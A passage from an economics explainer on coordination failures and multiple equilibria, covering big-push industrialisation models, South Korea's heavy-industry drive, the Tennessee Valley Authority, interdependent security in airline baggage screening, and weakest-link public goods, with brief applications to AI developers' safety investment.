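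If every sector has a factory, all 100 workers in each sector work in it. Twenty of them cover the fixed cost, and the other 80 make 160 units, which sell for 160. Wages come to 150, so each factory makes a profit of 10. The extra sales come from people spending their higher wages and the profits on one another's products. Since each firm makes a profit when the others build factories too, industrialisation is also an equilibrium.

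The model also has a critical mass. If a share n of the sectors have factories, employment must average 100 workers per sector, so n(20 + y/2) + (1 − n)y = 100. Solving for income gives y = (100 − 20n)/(1 − 0.5n).

| Sectors with factories | Income per sector | Workers per factory | Wages per factory | Profit per factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 100.0 | 70.0 | 105.0 | −5.0 |
| A quarter | 108.6 | 74.3 | 111.4 | −2.9 |
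| Half | 120.0 | 80.0 | 120.0 | 0.0 |
| Three quarters | 136.0 | 88.0 | 132.0 | 4.0 |
| All | 160.0 | 100.0 | 150.0 | 10.0 |

Once half the sectors have factories, the rest gain by building them. As in the ten-firm example, a government could subsidise the early adopters or avoid the expense by getting every firm to move at once. In an economy of 100 sectors, the subsidies would peak at about 72 a year, when a little over a quarter of the sectors had factories, and would fall to zero when half had them. Murphy and colleagues therefore expect a country that coordinates its investments to spend less on subsidies and tariffs than one that industrialises piecemeal.

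Income per sector rises by 60 in this example, but 50 of that only compensates workers for factory work they dislike. The net gain is the 10 of profit.

### How an unprofitable factory can help the others

Because of the higher factory wage, a lone factory loses 5 for its owners, but its 70 workers together earn 35 more than they would have in cottage production. Total income therefore rises by 30. People spend this money across all the other sectors, so each unprofitable factory brings the next one closer to profit.

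Without the wage premium, an unprofitable factory instead reduces sales in other sectors. Suppose factory workers earn 1 like everyone else and the fixed cost is 55 workers. A lone factory needs 105 workers to make 100 units, so it again loses 5. Its workers earn no more than before and its owners have 5 less to spend, so every other sector sells less. If all sectors build factories, each has 45 workers left after the fixed cost. They make only 90 units while wages come to 100, so each factory loses 10, compared with 5 for a lone factory.

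This result holds for any fixed cost. If a factory affects demand elsewhere only through its profits, it raises demand when it makes a profit and lowers demand when it makes a loss. If the first factory would make a loss, the second would make a larger one, so an industrialised equilibrium cannot exist alongside the cottage equilibrium. Murphy and colleagues note that much of the early writing on the big push overlooked this.

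The range of fixed costs that allows two equilibria also depends on the wage premium. A lone factory makes a loss if F is above L(α − 1 − v)/(α(1 + v)), and factories built together make a profit if F is below L(α − 1 − v)/α. With the numbers above, both equilibria exist if the fixed cost is between 16.7 and 25 workers. The upper limit is always 1 + v times the lower one, so a premium of 10 per cent leaves only a narrow range, and with no premium the range disappears.

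Murphy and colleagues found two other ways in which an unprofitable investment can help other firms. The first is that a firm that builds a factory now and earns from it later moves demand to a later period, when other new factories will also have goods to sell. Suppose there are two periods, 100 workers per sector and no wage premium, and a factory that takes 60 workers to build in the first period doubles productivity in the second. If savers don't mind waiting and ask for no interest, a lone factory earns 50 in the second period and loses 10 overall. If every sector builds, second-period income doubles to 200, and each factory earns 100 and gains 40 overall. If people dislike postponing their spending, interest rates rise and may make the investment unprofitable again.

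The other way is through shared facilities such as a railway, whose costs are mostly fixed. Every factory that uses the railway helps to pay for it, which makes it more likely to be available to the others. But investors may refuse to build a railway until they know that factories will follow, while the factories wait for the railway. A government that subsidises only the railway may end up with no customers for it, so it has to coordinate the users as well.

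The need for a railway can hold back industry even in a country that trades freely. The arguments about wages and timing are weaker there, because a factory can sell abroad even if local incomes are low. Murphy and colleagues reply that firms sell mostly to their home market. In countries with more than 20 million people, growth in domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the growth in industrial output between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Even in export-oriented South Korea, the figure was 53 per cent between 1955 and 1973.

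A company that owns many of the factories can coordinate them in place of a government, because it profits from the sales that one factory brings to another. It is in the same position as the company that bought the houses along the underground line. In *Finance and Governance in Developing Economies*, Morck (2011) considers large family-style business groups as an alternative to the state planners of the original theory.

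### The case for starting with a few industries

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had advised the Colombian government, opposed developing many industries at once. In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), he argued that a country able to plan and run dozens of new industries together would not be poor in the first place. He thought poor countries most lacked the ability to make and carry out investment decisions. He recommended unbalanced growth, in which a country starts with a few industries and investors then respond to the resulting shortages and opportunities.

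A new steel mill needs ore and coal, which makes it worthwhile to open a mine. Hirschman called this a backward linkage. The mill's steel may also make it worthwhile to produce tools, which is a forward linkage. Rosenstein-Rodan considered it risky to build an industry without suppliers or customers, but Hirschman saw this as a way to pressure others to invest.

The factory model shows when this can work. In the version above, no sector can start because each has a fixed cost of 20 workers. Suppose instead that fixed costs are spread evenly between 15 and 25 workers, so the average is still 20. The factory with the lowest fixed cost now earns 2.5 by itself, and the other sectors follow in turn, like the ten firms with unequal costs, until every sector has a factory. If fixed costs range from 10 to 30, growth starts even more easily but stops when about 55 per cent of sectors have factories,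 because the remaining sectors' fixed costs are too high even with the additional demand.

*Complementarities, Momentum, and the Evolution of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom, Qian and Roberts, 1991) gave a more general account of how such changes can build on themselves. It covered groups of activities that make one another more profitable, such as computer-aided design, flexible machine tools and short production runs. When computers get cheaper, design software becomes more attractive, which makes flexible machines more attractive. Greater use of each can then lead to improvements that lower its cost.

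The argument for momentum starts with a firm that, in one year, raises its use of some of these activities and lowers none. Because each activity makes the others more worthwhile, and past use makes each one cheaper, the firm's best choice the next year is at least as high for every activity. The same reasoning applies to each later year, so the firm's use of the activities never falls unless a change from outside interrupts the process.

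However, momentum rules out a reversal without guaranteeing that the economy reaches the best available outcome. If every sector has a fixed cost of 20, industrialisation never starts, and if costs range from 10 to 30, it stops a little over halfway. The disagreement between Rosenstein-Rodan and Hirschman is therefore partly about facts. If some industries are profitable by themselves and have strong effects on others, a country can begin with those. If no industry is profitable by itself, somebody has to bear the early losses or organise a joint start.

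Firms may also have reasons to stagger changes that work best together. *Learning, Complementarities, and Asynchronous Use of Technology*, which draws on cars, television broadcasting, electricity and railways, considers a firm that needs several inputs, one of which takes time to learn to use. If the firm bought everything at once, the other inputs would be underused until it had finished learning, so it does better to buy them later. *The Diffusion of Modern Manufacturing Practices*, which studies American clothing firms, finds that the benefits of combining practices may emerge over time. Both findings are consistent with the big push, which concerns many firms deciding separately. But a rule that required a firm to change everything on one day could impose costs that the firm would avoid if it set its own timetable.

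### Whether history or expectations decide

When an economy has two equilibria, one view is that history determines which one it reaches, because people respond to current conditions and so reinforce them. The other view is that expectations determine it, because people who expect an industrial economy invest in ways that bring it about. In *History vs. Expectations* (1989, final version 1991), Krugman worked out when each view is right.

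In his model, workers choose between two sectors. In the first, the wage is always 1. In the second, it starts below 1 and rises above 1 as more workers join, because each worker becomes more productive. The model has two equilibria, one with everyone in the first sector and one with everyone in the second.

If workers could move at no cost, they would all go wherever they expected the others to go, regardless of where they started. If moving is costly, a worker compares the cost with the whole future difference in wages, which depends on what other workers will do. Krugman calls the present value of that difference q. The number of workers who move each year is γq, so γ measures how quickly workers respond to a given gain. If r is the interest rate and w is the current wage in the second sector, then rq = (w − 1) + dq/dt. This means the return on having a place in the second sector is the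 current wage difference plus any change in the value of that place.

Krugman also assumes that every worker who joins the second sector raises its wage by the same amount, β. Expectations can then be decisive only if

r² < 4βγ.

If this condition holds, the economy can reach either equilibrium from a range of starting points that Krugman calls the overlap. Outside that range, the starting point determines which equilibrium the economy reaches. If the condition fails, there is no overlap, and workers always end up in the sector that pays more at the start.

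If people care little about the future (a high r), they don't act on what others will do later. If workers have little effect on one another's wages (a low β), there is little to coordinate. If people move slowly (a low γ), wages stay near their current level for years whatever anyone expects, so workers follow current pay. With β = 1 and an interest rate of 10 per cent, the overlap exists only if γ exceeds 0.0025. At 20 per cent, people would have to move four times as fast.

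Inside the overlap, a government might need only to convince people that the change will happen. Outside it, convincing everyone would not be enough, and the government would first have to move enough workers or firms, for example with subsidies. As Krugman points out, history plays no role in the model by Murphy and colleagues, because all firms decide at the same time and start from nothing. A nineteenth-century economy that took decades to build factories probably had a smaller overlap than one in which firms could switch within months.

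Even inside the overlap, the outcome can be hard to predict. In Krugman's model, workers may stay in the lower-paid sector for a long time because each expects the others to join it at some unknown date, although he regards most stories of this kind as silly.

### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

A temporary policy can have lasting effects even in an economy with only one equilibrium, because steel mills stand for decades and workers retain their skills. Stronger evidence of two equilibria would show that adoption by some firms leads others to adopt, and that this effect is large enough that the economy could have settled at a lower level.

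South Korea is the most closely studied case. In January 1973, President Park Chung-hee's government began a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The main motive was military, according to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025). The United States had announced in 1969 that it would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were sceptical. The World Bank had helped to block an earlier steel mill because it thought that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel and would do better to import it and make other things.

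The government directed loans to the chosen industries at interest rates about 5 percentage points below the usual ones, and gave them tax breaks and exemptions from import duties. After Park's assassination in 1979, the next government withdrew most of this support. The drive was a big push in scale, but its choice of a few industries was closer to Hirschman's advice. Rosenstein-Rodan had recommended light industries for Eastern Europe and thought that new heavy industry there would mostly waste resources.

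Lane compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986. Compared with levels before the drive, output grew over 100 per cent more in the targeted industries than in the others, and labour productivity grew over 15 per cent more. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. The gains continued after 1979, and some appeared only then. Industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew, which is evidence of forward linkages, but backward linkages seem to have been weak.

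These results show that the effects of the drive persisted, but not that Korea had two equilibria. Lane finds signs that firms learned by producing and that the knowledge spread to other plants. Such learning could keep an industry ahead after the subsidies ended even if the economy had only one long-run outcome. Comparing industries also measures only how much the targeted ones gained relative to the rest, not how industrialised the whole country would have been without the drive.

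Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, directly examined whether firms' decisions reinforced one another. They collected 1,634 contracts in which Korean firms acquired foreign technology between 1970 and 1982, mostly as blueprints or training from Japanese and American companies. During Korea's industrialisation drive, heavy manufacturing's share of the economy rose from 6 to 13 per cent, and new contracts in the sector quadrupled.

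To measure what firms gained from a contract, Choi and Shim compared them with firms whose foreign partners had cancelled an approved contract for reasons of their own, such as bankruptcy or a change of management. They matched each firm that lost its contract with up to three in the same industry and area that had signed in the same year and whose contracts went ahead. Seven years later, the firms that got the technology had 61 per cent higher sales and 101 per cent higher productivity, measured by revenue. There were only 38 matches, but the two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts.

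Choi and Shim then estimated how a firm's adoption of new technology affected other firms nearby. Simply comparing areas could mislead, because an area with good prospects may attract new technology and also grow for other reasons, so they used decisions that large business groups made elsewhere. If Samsung's electronics firms in Suwon adopted new technology, for example, its firms in Ulsan, 283 kilometres away, were likely to do so too, for reasons that had little to do with Ulsan. Choi and Shim could then see how other firms in Ulsan responded.

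When the local share of adopters rose by 1 percentage point, sales at firms that never adopted rose by 2.7 per cent. The same increase raised a firm's probability of signing a new contract by 0.85 percentage points, compared with an average of about 6 per cent a year. This is direct evidence of strategic complementarity, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.65 points. The simple comparison shows no effect. Choi and Shim give several reasons why it could understate the effect, including errors in the measured shares and subsidies to weaker firms.

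Complementarity produces two equilibria only if its effects are strong enough, and a model was built to test whether they were. In the model, each firm becomes more productive if it adopts and also if many nearby firms adopted in the previous period. These spillovers make goods cheaper, including the goods a firm must buy to install new technology, so high adoption in one period encourages more in the next. If adoption required only labour, higher wages would cancel this effect.

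A graph of this period's adoption against the last period's can then be S-shaped. Adoption stays constant where the curve crosses the 45-degree line, which it can do at a low level, a high level and an unstable point between them. The unstable point works like a critical mass, so a temporary subsidy that moves adoption past it has a permanent effect. The low and high levels exist together only if the direct gains and the spillovers are both of medium size. If they are too weak, few firms ever adopt, and if they are strong enough, most adopt without help. Because firms respond to past adoption, the starting point, or what Krugman calls history, determines the whole path.

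The model has two long-run outcomes when its values are based on the Korean estimates. The subsidies cost about 0.6 per cent of GDP, and without them the country would have settled at the lower outcome. Heavy manufacturing's share of GDP would have been 3.59 percentage points (27 per cent) smaller, and the share of its output exported would have been 39 per cent smaller. The drive raised overall welfare by 14.6 per cent, but regional effects ranged from a loss of 1.2 per cent to a gain of 83.8 per cent.

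Market size also mattered. Heavy manufacturing's share would have risen by 2.46 points instead of 3.59 if a new highway had not cut travel times, and it would not have risen at all without trade in heavy goods between regions. Firms with few customers could not recover the cost of new technology even when their neighbours had adopted it.

The only evidence among these results that Korea had two equilibria is the model's lower outcome, which nobody can check by observing Korea without the subsidies. The estimated effects have also changed a good deal between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Choi and Shim, 2024), put the increase in heavy manufacturing's share of GDP at 8.6 per cent and in its share of exports at 16.2 per cent. The finding that firms were more likely to adopt when others nearby had done so depends less on the model and deserves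 more confidence.

Large effects do not require two equilibria either. *Big Push in Distorted Economies* examines policies and market conditions that hold back productive firms. When firms' adoption decisions strongly reinforce one another, these obstacles can reduce income over three times as much as they otherwise would, even if the economy has only one equilibrium. The model accounts for nearly all of the income gap between India and the United States without any coordination failure. A country with only one equilibrium would gain from removing the obstacles, but the effects of a brief push would fade if the obstacles remained.

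### Temporary pushes in Tennessee and India

In the United States, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, roads and other public works in a poor part of the South. Kline and Moretti (2014), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared its region with areas where politicians had proposed similar authorities but Congress never approved them. Employment in both farming and manufacturing grew faster in the Tennessee Valley while the federal subsidies lasted. When the subsidies ended, farming lost its gains, but manufacturing employment kept growing faster than in the comparison areas for decades.

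The contrast suggests that factories attracted other factories, perhaps because they could share suppliers and skilled workers. But Kline and Moretti found that this clustering brought little benefit to the country as a whole, because the valley's gains from it were roughly offset by losses in the places where those factories would otherwise have been. The public works themselves raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 per cent.

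The losses cancel the gains because clustering had about the same proportional effect everywhere. If 10 per cent more manufacturing raises productivity by the same percentage in a sparse county as in a dense one, moving factories between them changes where goods are made but adds little to total output. This is close to Young's objection to counting the higher house prices along the underground line. A national gain would be more likely if productivity jumped once an area passed a critical mass, but Kline and Moretti found no clear sign of this. Their study therefore shows lasting local effects but gives no good evidence that the valley or the country had two equilibria.

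India's cash shortage provided a test of a faster kind of adoption. On 8 November 2016, the government cancelled the two largest banknotes in common use, which made up 86 per cent of the currency by value. People could exchange them for new notes, but banks ran short of these for several months. Shopkeepers could keep trading by accepting electronic payments. These payments are a natural case of complementarity, since a shop gains more from accepting them when more customers use them, and customers gain more when more shops accept them.

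Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, used records from a large provider of electronic wallets. Some districts had worse cash shortages because fewer of their deposits were in the banks that distributed new notes. Shops in these districts adopted the wallet more often, and use remained higher after cash returned. New shops also kept joining after the shortage ended. Habit or the one-off cost of signing up could explain why existing users stayed, but on their own they don't easily explain why new shops joined.

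Using a model based on these data, Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been 45 per cent lower if shops' decisions had not reinforced one another. They also find that a longer shortage of the same initial size would have increased adoption further, apparently because users needed time to join before the network could grow without pressure from the shortage. The study provides good evidence of complementarity and persistence, but it does not rule out that electronic payments would have spread later without the shock.

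## Airline baggage screening and protection that depends on others

In the earlier cases, firms depended on one another for compatible equipment, customers or know-how. Firms are also interdependent when an accident at one can harm the others. A precaution then gives a firm only partial protection unless the others take it too, and partial protection may not be worth the cost. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem for airline baggage screening. The model has both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium, but only for a limited range of costs. If a precaution instead protects a firm completely, firms tend to free-ride on one another.

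### Two airlines and a transferred bag

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked the bag containing the bomb onto Malta Airlines, which had minimal security procedures. The bag went onto a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then onto flight 103 at Heathrow. According to Heal and Kunreuther in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, staff at both airports assumed that someone had inspected the bag in Malta, so they did not inspect it themselves.

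The model has two identical airlines. Each can pay c to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. An airline that does not screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes. It also exposes the other airline to a chance q of a bomb in a transferred bag. Airlines have no time to check transferred bags, so screening removes the risk from bags checked in with the airline but not from bags transferred from the other airline. A bombing costs the airline L, and a second bomb on the same plane adds nothing to the loss.

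Suppose that L = 1,000, p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and c = 90. (Real chances are far smaller.) The table shows what one airline can expect to pay.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | c = 90 | c + qL = 290 |
| This airline does not screen | pL = 100 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening costs 90 and prevents an expected loss of 100, so the airline screens. It would do so whenever c is below pL. If the other airline does not screen, the airline's expected cost is 290 with screening and 280 without it, so it does not screen. The two formulas in the right-hand column show that screening lowers the airline's expected cost in this case only if c is below p(1 − q)L, which is 80.

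Screening is worth less to an airline when its neighbour is careless, because a plane can be lost only once. One time in five, a transferred bag would destroy the plane anyway, so removing the airline's own risk helps only the other four times. If the losses from two bombs added up, screening would be worth 100 whatever the neighbour did, and the airlines' screening decisions would not be strategic complements.

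If screening costs 90, there are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen and pay 90 each, or neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

### How often there are two outcomes

The result depends on a cost between 80 and 100. Other costs lead to a single outcome.

| Cost of screening | Equilibrium | What the airlines would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both screen | Both screening |
| 80 to 100 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screening |
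| 100 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screening |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screening |

At costs between 100 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma. This range is nine times as wide as the one with two equilibria. In general, the range with two equilibria is pqL wide and the prisoner's dilemma range is (1 − p)qL wide. If p, an airline's own chance of disaster, is one in a million, the prisoner's dilemma range is almost a million times as wide as the other. The range with two equilibria is therefore narrow for rare disasters, although Kunreuther and Heal write that two equilibria exist for a wide range of costs and risks.

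The chances are larger if a single bombing would bankrupt an airline, since the airline should then count the risk over years of flights instead of one trip. Kunreuther and Heal don't estimate real screening costs, but they mention that airlines asked the government to pay for security measures. We would expect this if screening cost an airline more than it saved even when all airlines screened, though companies usually welcome public money anyway.

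As in the ten-firm examples, a government could stop enforcing a screening rule only if a safe equilibrium exists. With a cost of 90, a fine of slightly more than 10 would make an airline screen even if the other did not. With a cost of 150, the fine would have to exceed 70 to get the first airline to screen and stay above 50 to keep both screening.

Kunreuther and Heal also consider making airlines liable for bombs that they pass on. An airline would then screen whenever c was below (p + q)L, or 300 here, which includes every cost at which the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma. Liability would be hard to prove, since investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. Interdependence also limits what insurance can do. An insurer that covers only one airline can cut that airline's premium by only 80 for screening if the other airline does not screen. A single insurer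 covering both could require both to screen and cut each premium by 100. The joint insurer that one expert proposed for AI developers would have the same advantage.

The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, could have required its members to screen bags and to refuse those from airlines that did not. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that this might have made it unnecessary for the government to impose screening. The railways that expected to turn away freight cars without the standard coupler were counting on a similar threat.

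### From two airlines to many

Adding airlines changes the result only a little, because a dangerous bag can end up on only one plane. If each airline that does not screen is equally likely to pass a bomb to any of the others, the chance that an airline receives one when none of the other n − 1 screen is 1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. For ten airlines, with the same p, q and L as before, this is about 18 per cent. Screening is then worth 81.7 to an airline if none of the others screen, compared with 80 with two airlines. Two equilibria therefore exist for costs between 81.7 and 100. At a cost of 90, an airline gains by screening once five of the other nine do, so the critical mass is five.

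A computer virus is different because it can damage every machine on a network. Suppose each unprotected computer has a 10 per cent chance of catching a virus from outside the network, and the virus always spreads to all the others. Software protects a computer only against viruses from outside the network. Protection would be worth 100 to an owner if everyone else had it. If nobody else has it, it is worth only 38.7 on a network of ten computers and 0.6 on a network of fifty. As the network grows, the unsafe equilibrium becomes possible at almost any price for the software.

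Kunreuther and Heal apply the same reasoning to divisions of one company. A single trader in Singapore destroyed the British bank Barings, so managers elsewhere in the bank could only partly protect their jobs by being careful. A disaster that ended all AI firms' profits would resemble the virus more than the bomb. In finance, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this kind of spillover to explain why firms that use AI agents would invest too little in security. This underinvestment could arise in a game with two equilibria or in a prisoner's dilemma.

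### Finding the firms that bring in the rest

A government that wants to move an industry to the safe equilibrium may need to persuade only some of the firms. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) define a tipping set as a group whose adoption leaves only one possible equilibrium, in which everyone else adopts too. The smallest such set is the most useful. Among the ten identical airlines, any five are enough, but when firms differ, it matters which ones adopt.

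Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give an example with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 per cent chance of a bomb from their own bags, and screening costs each of them 85. They also each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a bomb on, while Airline 3 has a 50 per cent chance. In each case, the chance is split equally between the other two airlines. A bombing again costs 1,000.

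If nobody screens, Airline 1 avoids a transferred bomb with a probability of 0.75 × 0.95, or 71.25 per cent, so screening is worth 71.25 to it, which is less than the cost. If only Airline 2 screened, the value would rise to 75, which is still too little. If Airline 3 screens, the value rises to 95, and Airlines 1 and 2, which pose smaller risks, both start to screen, so Airline 3 is a tipping set by itself. (Heal and Kunreuther print 90 instead of 95, which leads to the same result.)

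A slightly different cost would turn this into a cascade, in which firms follow one at a time. If Airline 2's cost were 97, it would not start screening when only Airline 3 screened. It would wait until Airline 1 had also started, which would raise the value of Airline 2's own screening to 100.

One can find the smallest tipping set by ranking the firms by how much each one's adoption strengthens the others' reasons to adopt, then adding firms from the top of the list until the rest would follow. The first firm on this list may be the most reluctant to adopt, whereas in the ten-firm example with unequal costs, the firm with the lowest cost adopted first. In a more general model, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) find that the smallest group is also the cheapest to bring in.

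The ranking is reliable only if each firm affects all the others equally. An airline that transfers thousands of bags to two partners may pose a large total risk, but its screening would not protect airlines that never receive its bags.

Real airlines do not meet this condition. In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz used 35,362 reservations made on one day in August 2002 to count passenger transfers among 122 airlines, and assumed that bags followed the same pattern. They then simulated airlines that gradually adjusted their spending on screening to reduce their expected costs. The smaller airlines soon invested fully. The dozen or so busiest invested nothing, because they received so many bags from others that their own screening gave them too little protection.

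Kearns and Ortiz then held the three busiest airlines at full investment. All the others moved to full investment, whatever their starting levels. Some did so late, including the fifth busiest, which changed course only after several other airlines had.

The simulation shows that a real pattern of transfers can give a few firms this much influence, but it does not show that the airlines of 2002 were close to tipping. Kearns and Ortiz had no data on costs or on the risk from each airline's own bags, so they chose illustrative values. They set the cost of screening at 90 per cent of the expected loss it would prevent at an isolated airline. At that cost, an airline declines to invest only if its chance of receiving a bomb from the others exceeds 10 per cent, far above any realistic figure for a flight.

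They also proved that irregular networks are hard to analyse in general. Deciding whether any equilibrium is consistent with given choices by some of the firms is NP-complete, even if each firm directly affects at most three others, so no known method is fast for every large network. A regulator could still test likely groups by simulation, as Kearns and Ortiz did with the three busiest airlines.

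### When protection replaces a neighbour's protection

In this model, an airline has more reason to screen bags when other airlines do, because its own screening does not protect it from bags transferred from them. The Israeli airline El Al was an exception because it also checked transferred bags. Heal and Kunreuther show that when screening gives complete protection, an airline has less reason to invest in it if others do.

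Suppose each airline in the first example can check every bag it carries for 150. If the other airline checks nothing, full checking removes an expected loss of 280, so it is worth the price. If the other airline checks everything, full checking removes an expected loss of only 100, so it is not. One airline therefore pays 150 for full checks, while the other pays nothing and expects to lose 100. The choices are now strategic substitutes, because each airline gains less from checking when the other checks.

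Vaccination works the same way if a vaccine protects fully and people can catch the disease only from one another. When everyone else is vaccinated, the last person gains nothing from the vaccine. Heal and Kunreuther show that in such cases no group can tip the rest into protecting themselves. The same holds for research, because of the free-riding described earlier.

A rule against accepting bags from careless airlines also gives complete protection. It therefore removes the complementarity from shared risk, but it can create a commercial one, because each airline that joins the boycott takes more transfer traffic away from those that do not screen.

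Airlines have a further reason to follow others in screening bags if attackers look for the weakest target, as Heal and Kunreuther think the Lockerbie bombers probably did when they chose Malta. If each airline that screens makes an attack on the remaining ones more likely, those airlines have more to gain from screening, and a smaller group can tip the rest into doing it.

The safe equilibrium is not necessarily better for the firms in this case. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of burglar alarms that deter thieves from one house and send them to another. Suppose that a burglar will rob one of ten houses at random, causing a loss of 1,000, and that an alarm costs 150. If no house has an alarm, each household expects to lose 100, so none would buy one. But if four households have alarms, the other six each expect to lose 167, so they buy alarms too. All ten then pay 150 to avoid a loss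 of 100. No household would gain by removing its alarm, because the burglar would then rob that house. The economist Avinash Dixit called such a situation entrapment.

Whether this is a waste depends on what the attackers do next. If they give up when every target is secure, the benefit to people outside the industry may exceed the extra cost. If they find other victims, each firm's precautions have mostly moved the harm to someone else. The same question would arise if AI developers' safeguards drove would-be criminals to the least protected model.

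### The weakest contributor, the sum and the best contributor

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a broader distinction that helps predict which practices firms will copy and which they will leave to others. Protection can depend on the lowest effort anyone makes, the sum of everyone's efforts, or the highest effort. If each stretch of a sea wall has a separate owner, the wall protects only as well as its lowest point. If the owners build one wall together, its strength depends on their total work. If they build several walls one behind another, only the highest may matter.

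Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out the consequences for computer systems. Suppose two firms share a system. If it depended on Firm A alone, Firm A would find it worthwhile to spend six hours a week maintaining it. Firm B, in the same position, would spend four.

If reliability depends on the lower of the two firms' efforts, neither firm gains by doing more than the other. Any equal effort from zero to four hours is an equilibrium, and both firms prefer the equilibrium at four hours. Up to that level, each firm matches the other hour for hour, a response that Cooper and John found necessary for multiple equilibria.

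If the sum of the hours matters, Firm A works six hours and Firm B none, because six is more than Firm B would choose to work on its own. If only the higher effort matters, one firm again does all the work. Theory therefore predicts the least free-riding when the weakest contributor sets the level of protection and the most when the strongest does. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

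A public first move has opposite effects in these cases. When protection depends on the lowest effort, a firm that commits to four hours can expect the other to match it, so they reach the best equilibrium without a mandate. When protection depends on the sum of efforts, Firm A may commit to doing nothing, because it knows that Firm B will then work four hours. Total effort falls from six hours to four. Voluntary announcements are therefore more promising for practices in which one careless firm can undo everyone else's work.

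When firms' costs differ, adding more firms can also lower or raise safety, depending on how their efforts combine. In a weakest-link system, where safety depends on the lowest effort, a larger group is more likely to include a firm for which precautions are very expensive. That firm limits everyone's safety, and the few firms that remain outside can make the rest of the effort worthless. If safety depends on the sum of efforts, a larger group is more likely to include a firm that can provide protection cheaply, so persuading nearly all firms may be unnecessary.

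AI safety practices include examples of both. If one developer finds a better way to test models and publishes it, every other developer can use the method. If several developers hold a dangerous model, thieves who want to copy it need to break into only the least secure developer.

### An AI supplier and the firms that use its model

In Tsoy's model, discussed earlier, the supplier of an AI model and the companies that build products on it can both pay for safety training. Each company has a level of safety beyond which more training would cost the company more than the accidents it prevents. The company pays only for the training still needed to reach that level after the supplier has done its share.

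If a company would use k₀ training examples of its own when starting from nothing, and the supplier uses n, the company adds

k = k₀ − n^ρ,

or none if this is negative. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the supplier's general examples suit the company's product. Suppose that k₀ is 100 and ρ is 0.5.

| Supplier's examples | Their worth to the company | Examples the company adds | Total |
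|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

When the supplier spends more on safety, the company spends less, but their combined spending never falls. In the approximation that Tsoy uses to solve the model, a company's safety spending does not depend on its competitors' spending, so companies have no reason to copy one another and no group of them can tip the rest.

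A legal minimum for the supplier may therefore leave the finished products no safer. Raising the supplier's effort from 2,500 examples to 6,400 shifts work from the companies to the supplier, though it can save money because the supplier's training serves all the companies. To make the products safer, a regulator must push the supplier past the point at which companies stop adding their own training, or set a higher minimum for the products. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and warns that very strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market or lead companies to stop using the model.

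## Laboratory groups and the choice between outcomes

A model can show that an industry has two equilibria without predicting which one the firms will reach. Historical cases rarely settle this either, because nobody knows exactly what each railway or Korean manufacturer stood to gain from its choices. Laboratory experimenters set the payoffs themselves and can start many identical groups from the same point. They have found that large groups whose members cannot talk usually end up at the worst equilibrium, while pairs usually reach the best. Higher rewards, clear messages and gradual steps all help, but none works every time.

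### The risk of adopting alone

People might choose the equilibrium that all of them like best. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this payoff dominance and gave it first priority in their 1988 theory of how players choose among equilibria. But a player who aims for that equilibrium can lose if the others do not. In the ten-firm example, a firm that adopts the test gains 4.1 if all nine rivals adopt and loses 4.0 if none do.

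Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, takes this danger into account. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one the players reach if each assumes the other is equally likely to choose either option and picks the option with the higher average payoff. Screening was worth 100 to each of the two airlines if the other screened and 80 if the other did not, an average of 90. Both equilibria exist at any cost between 80 and 100, but screening is risk-dominant only below 90.

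A common extension to more than two players treats every possible number of adopters as equally likely. A firm with nine rivals then expects 4.5 of them to adopt on average, so its expected gain from adopting is −4 + 0.9 × 4.5, or 0.05 million dollars, and it adopts. If the test cost 4.1 million, the expected gain would be −0.05 million and the firm would not adopt, even though each firm would earn 8.5 million if all ten adopted and 0 if none did.

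### Why small doubts about costs matter

In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a reason for the seemingly arbitrary assumption of equal chances. In their model, called a global game, each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later extended the argument to large groups and used it to explain speculative attacks on currencies.

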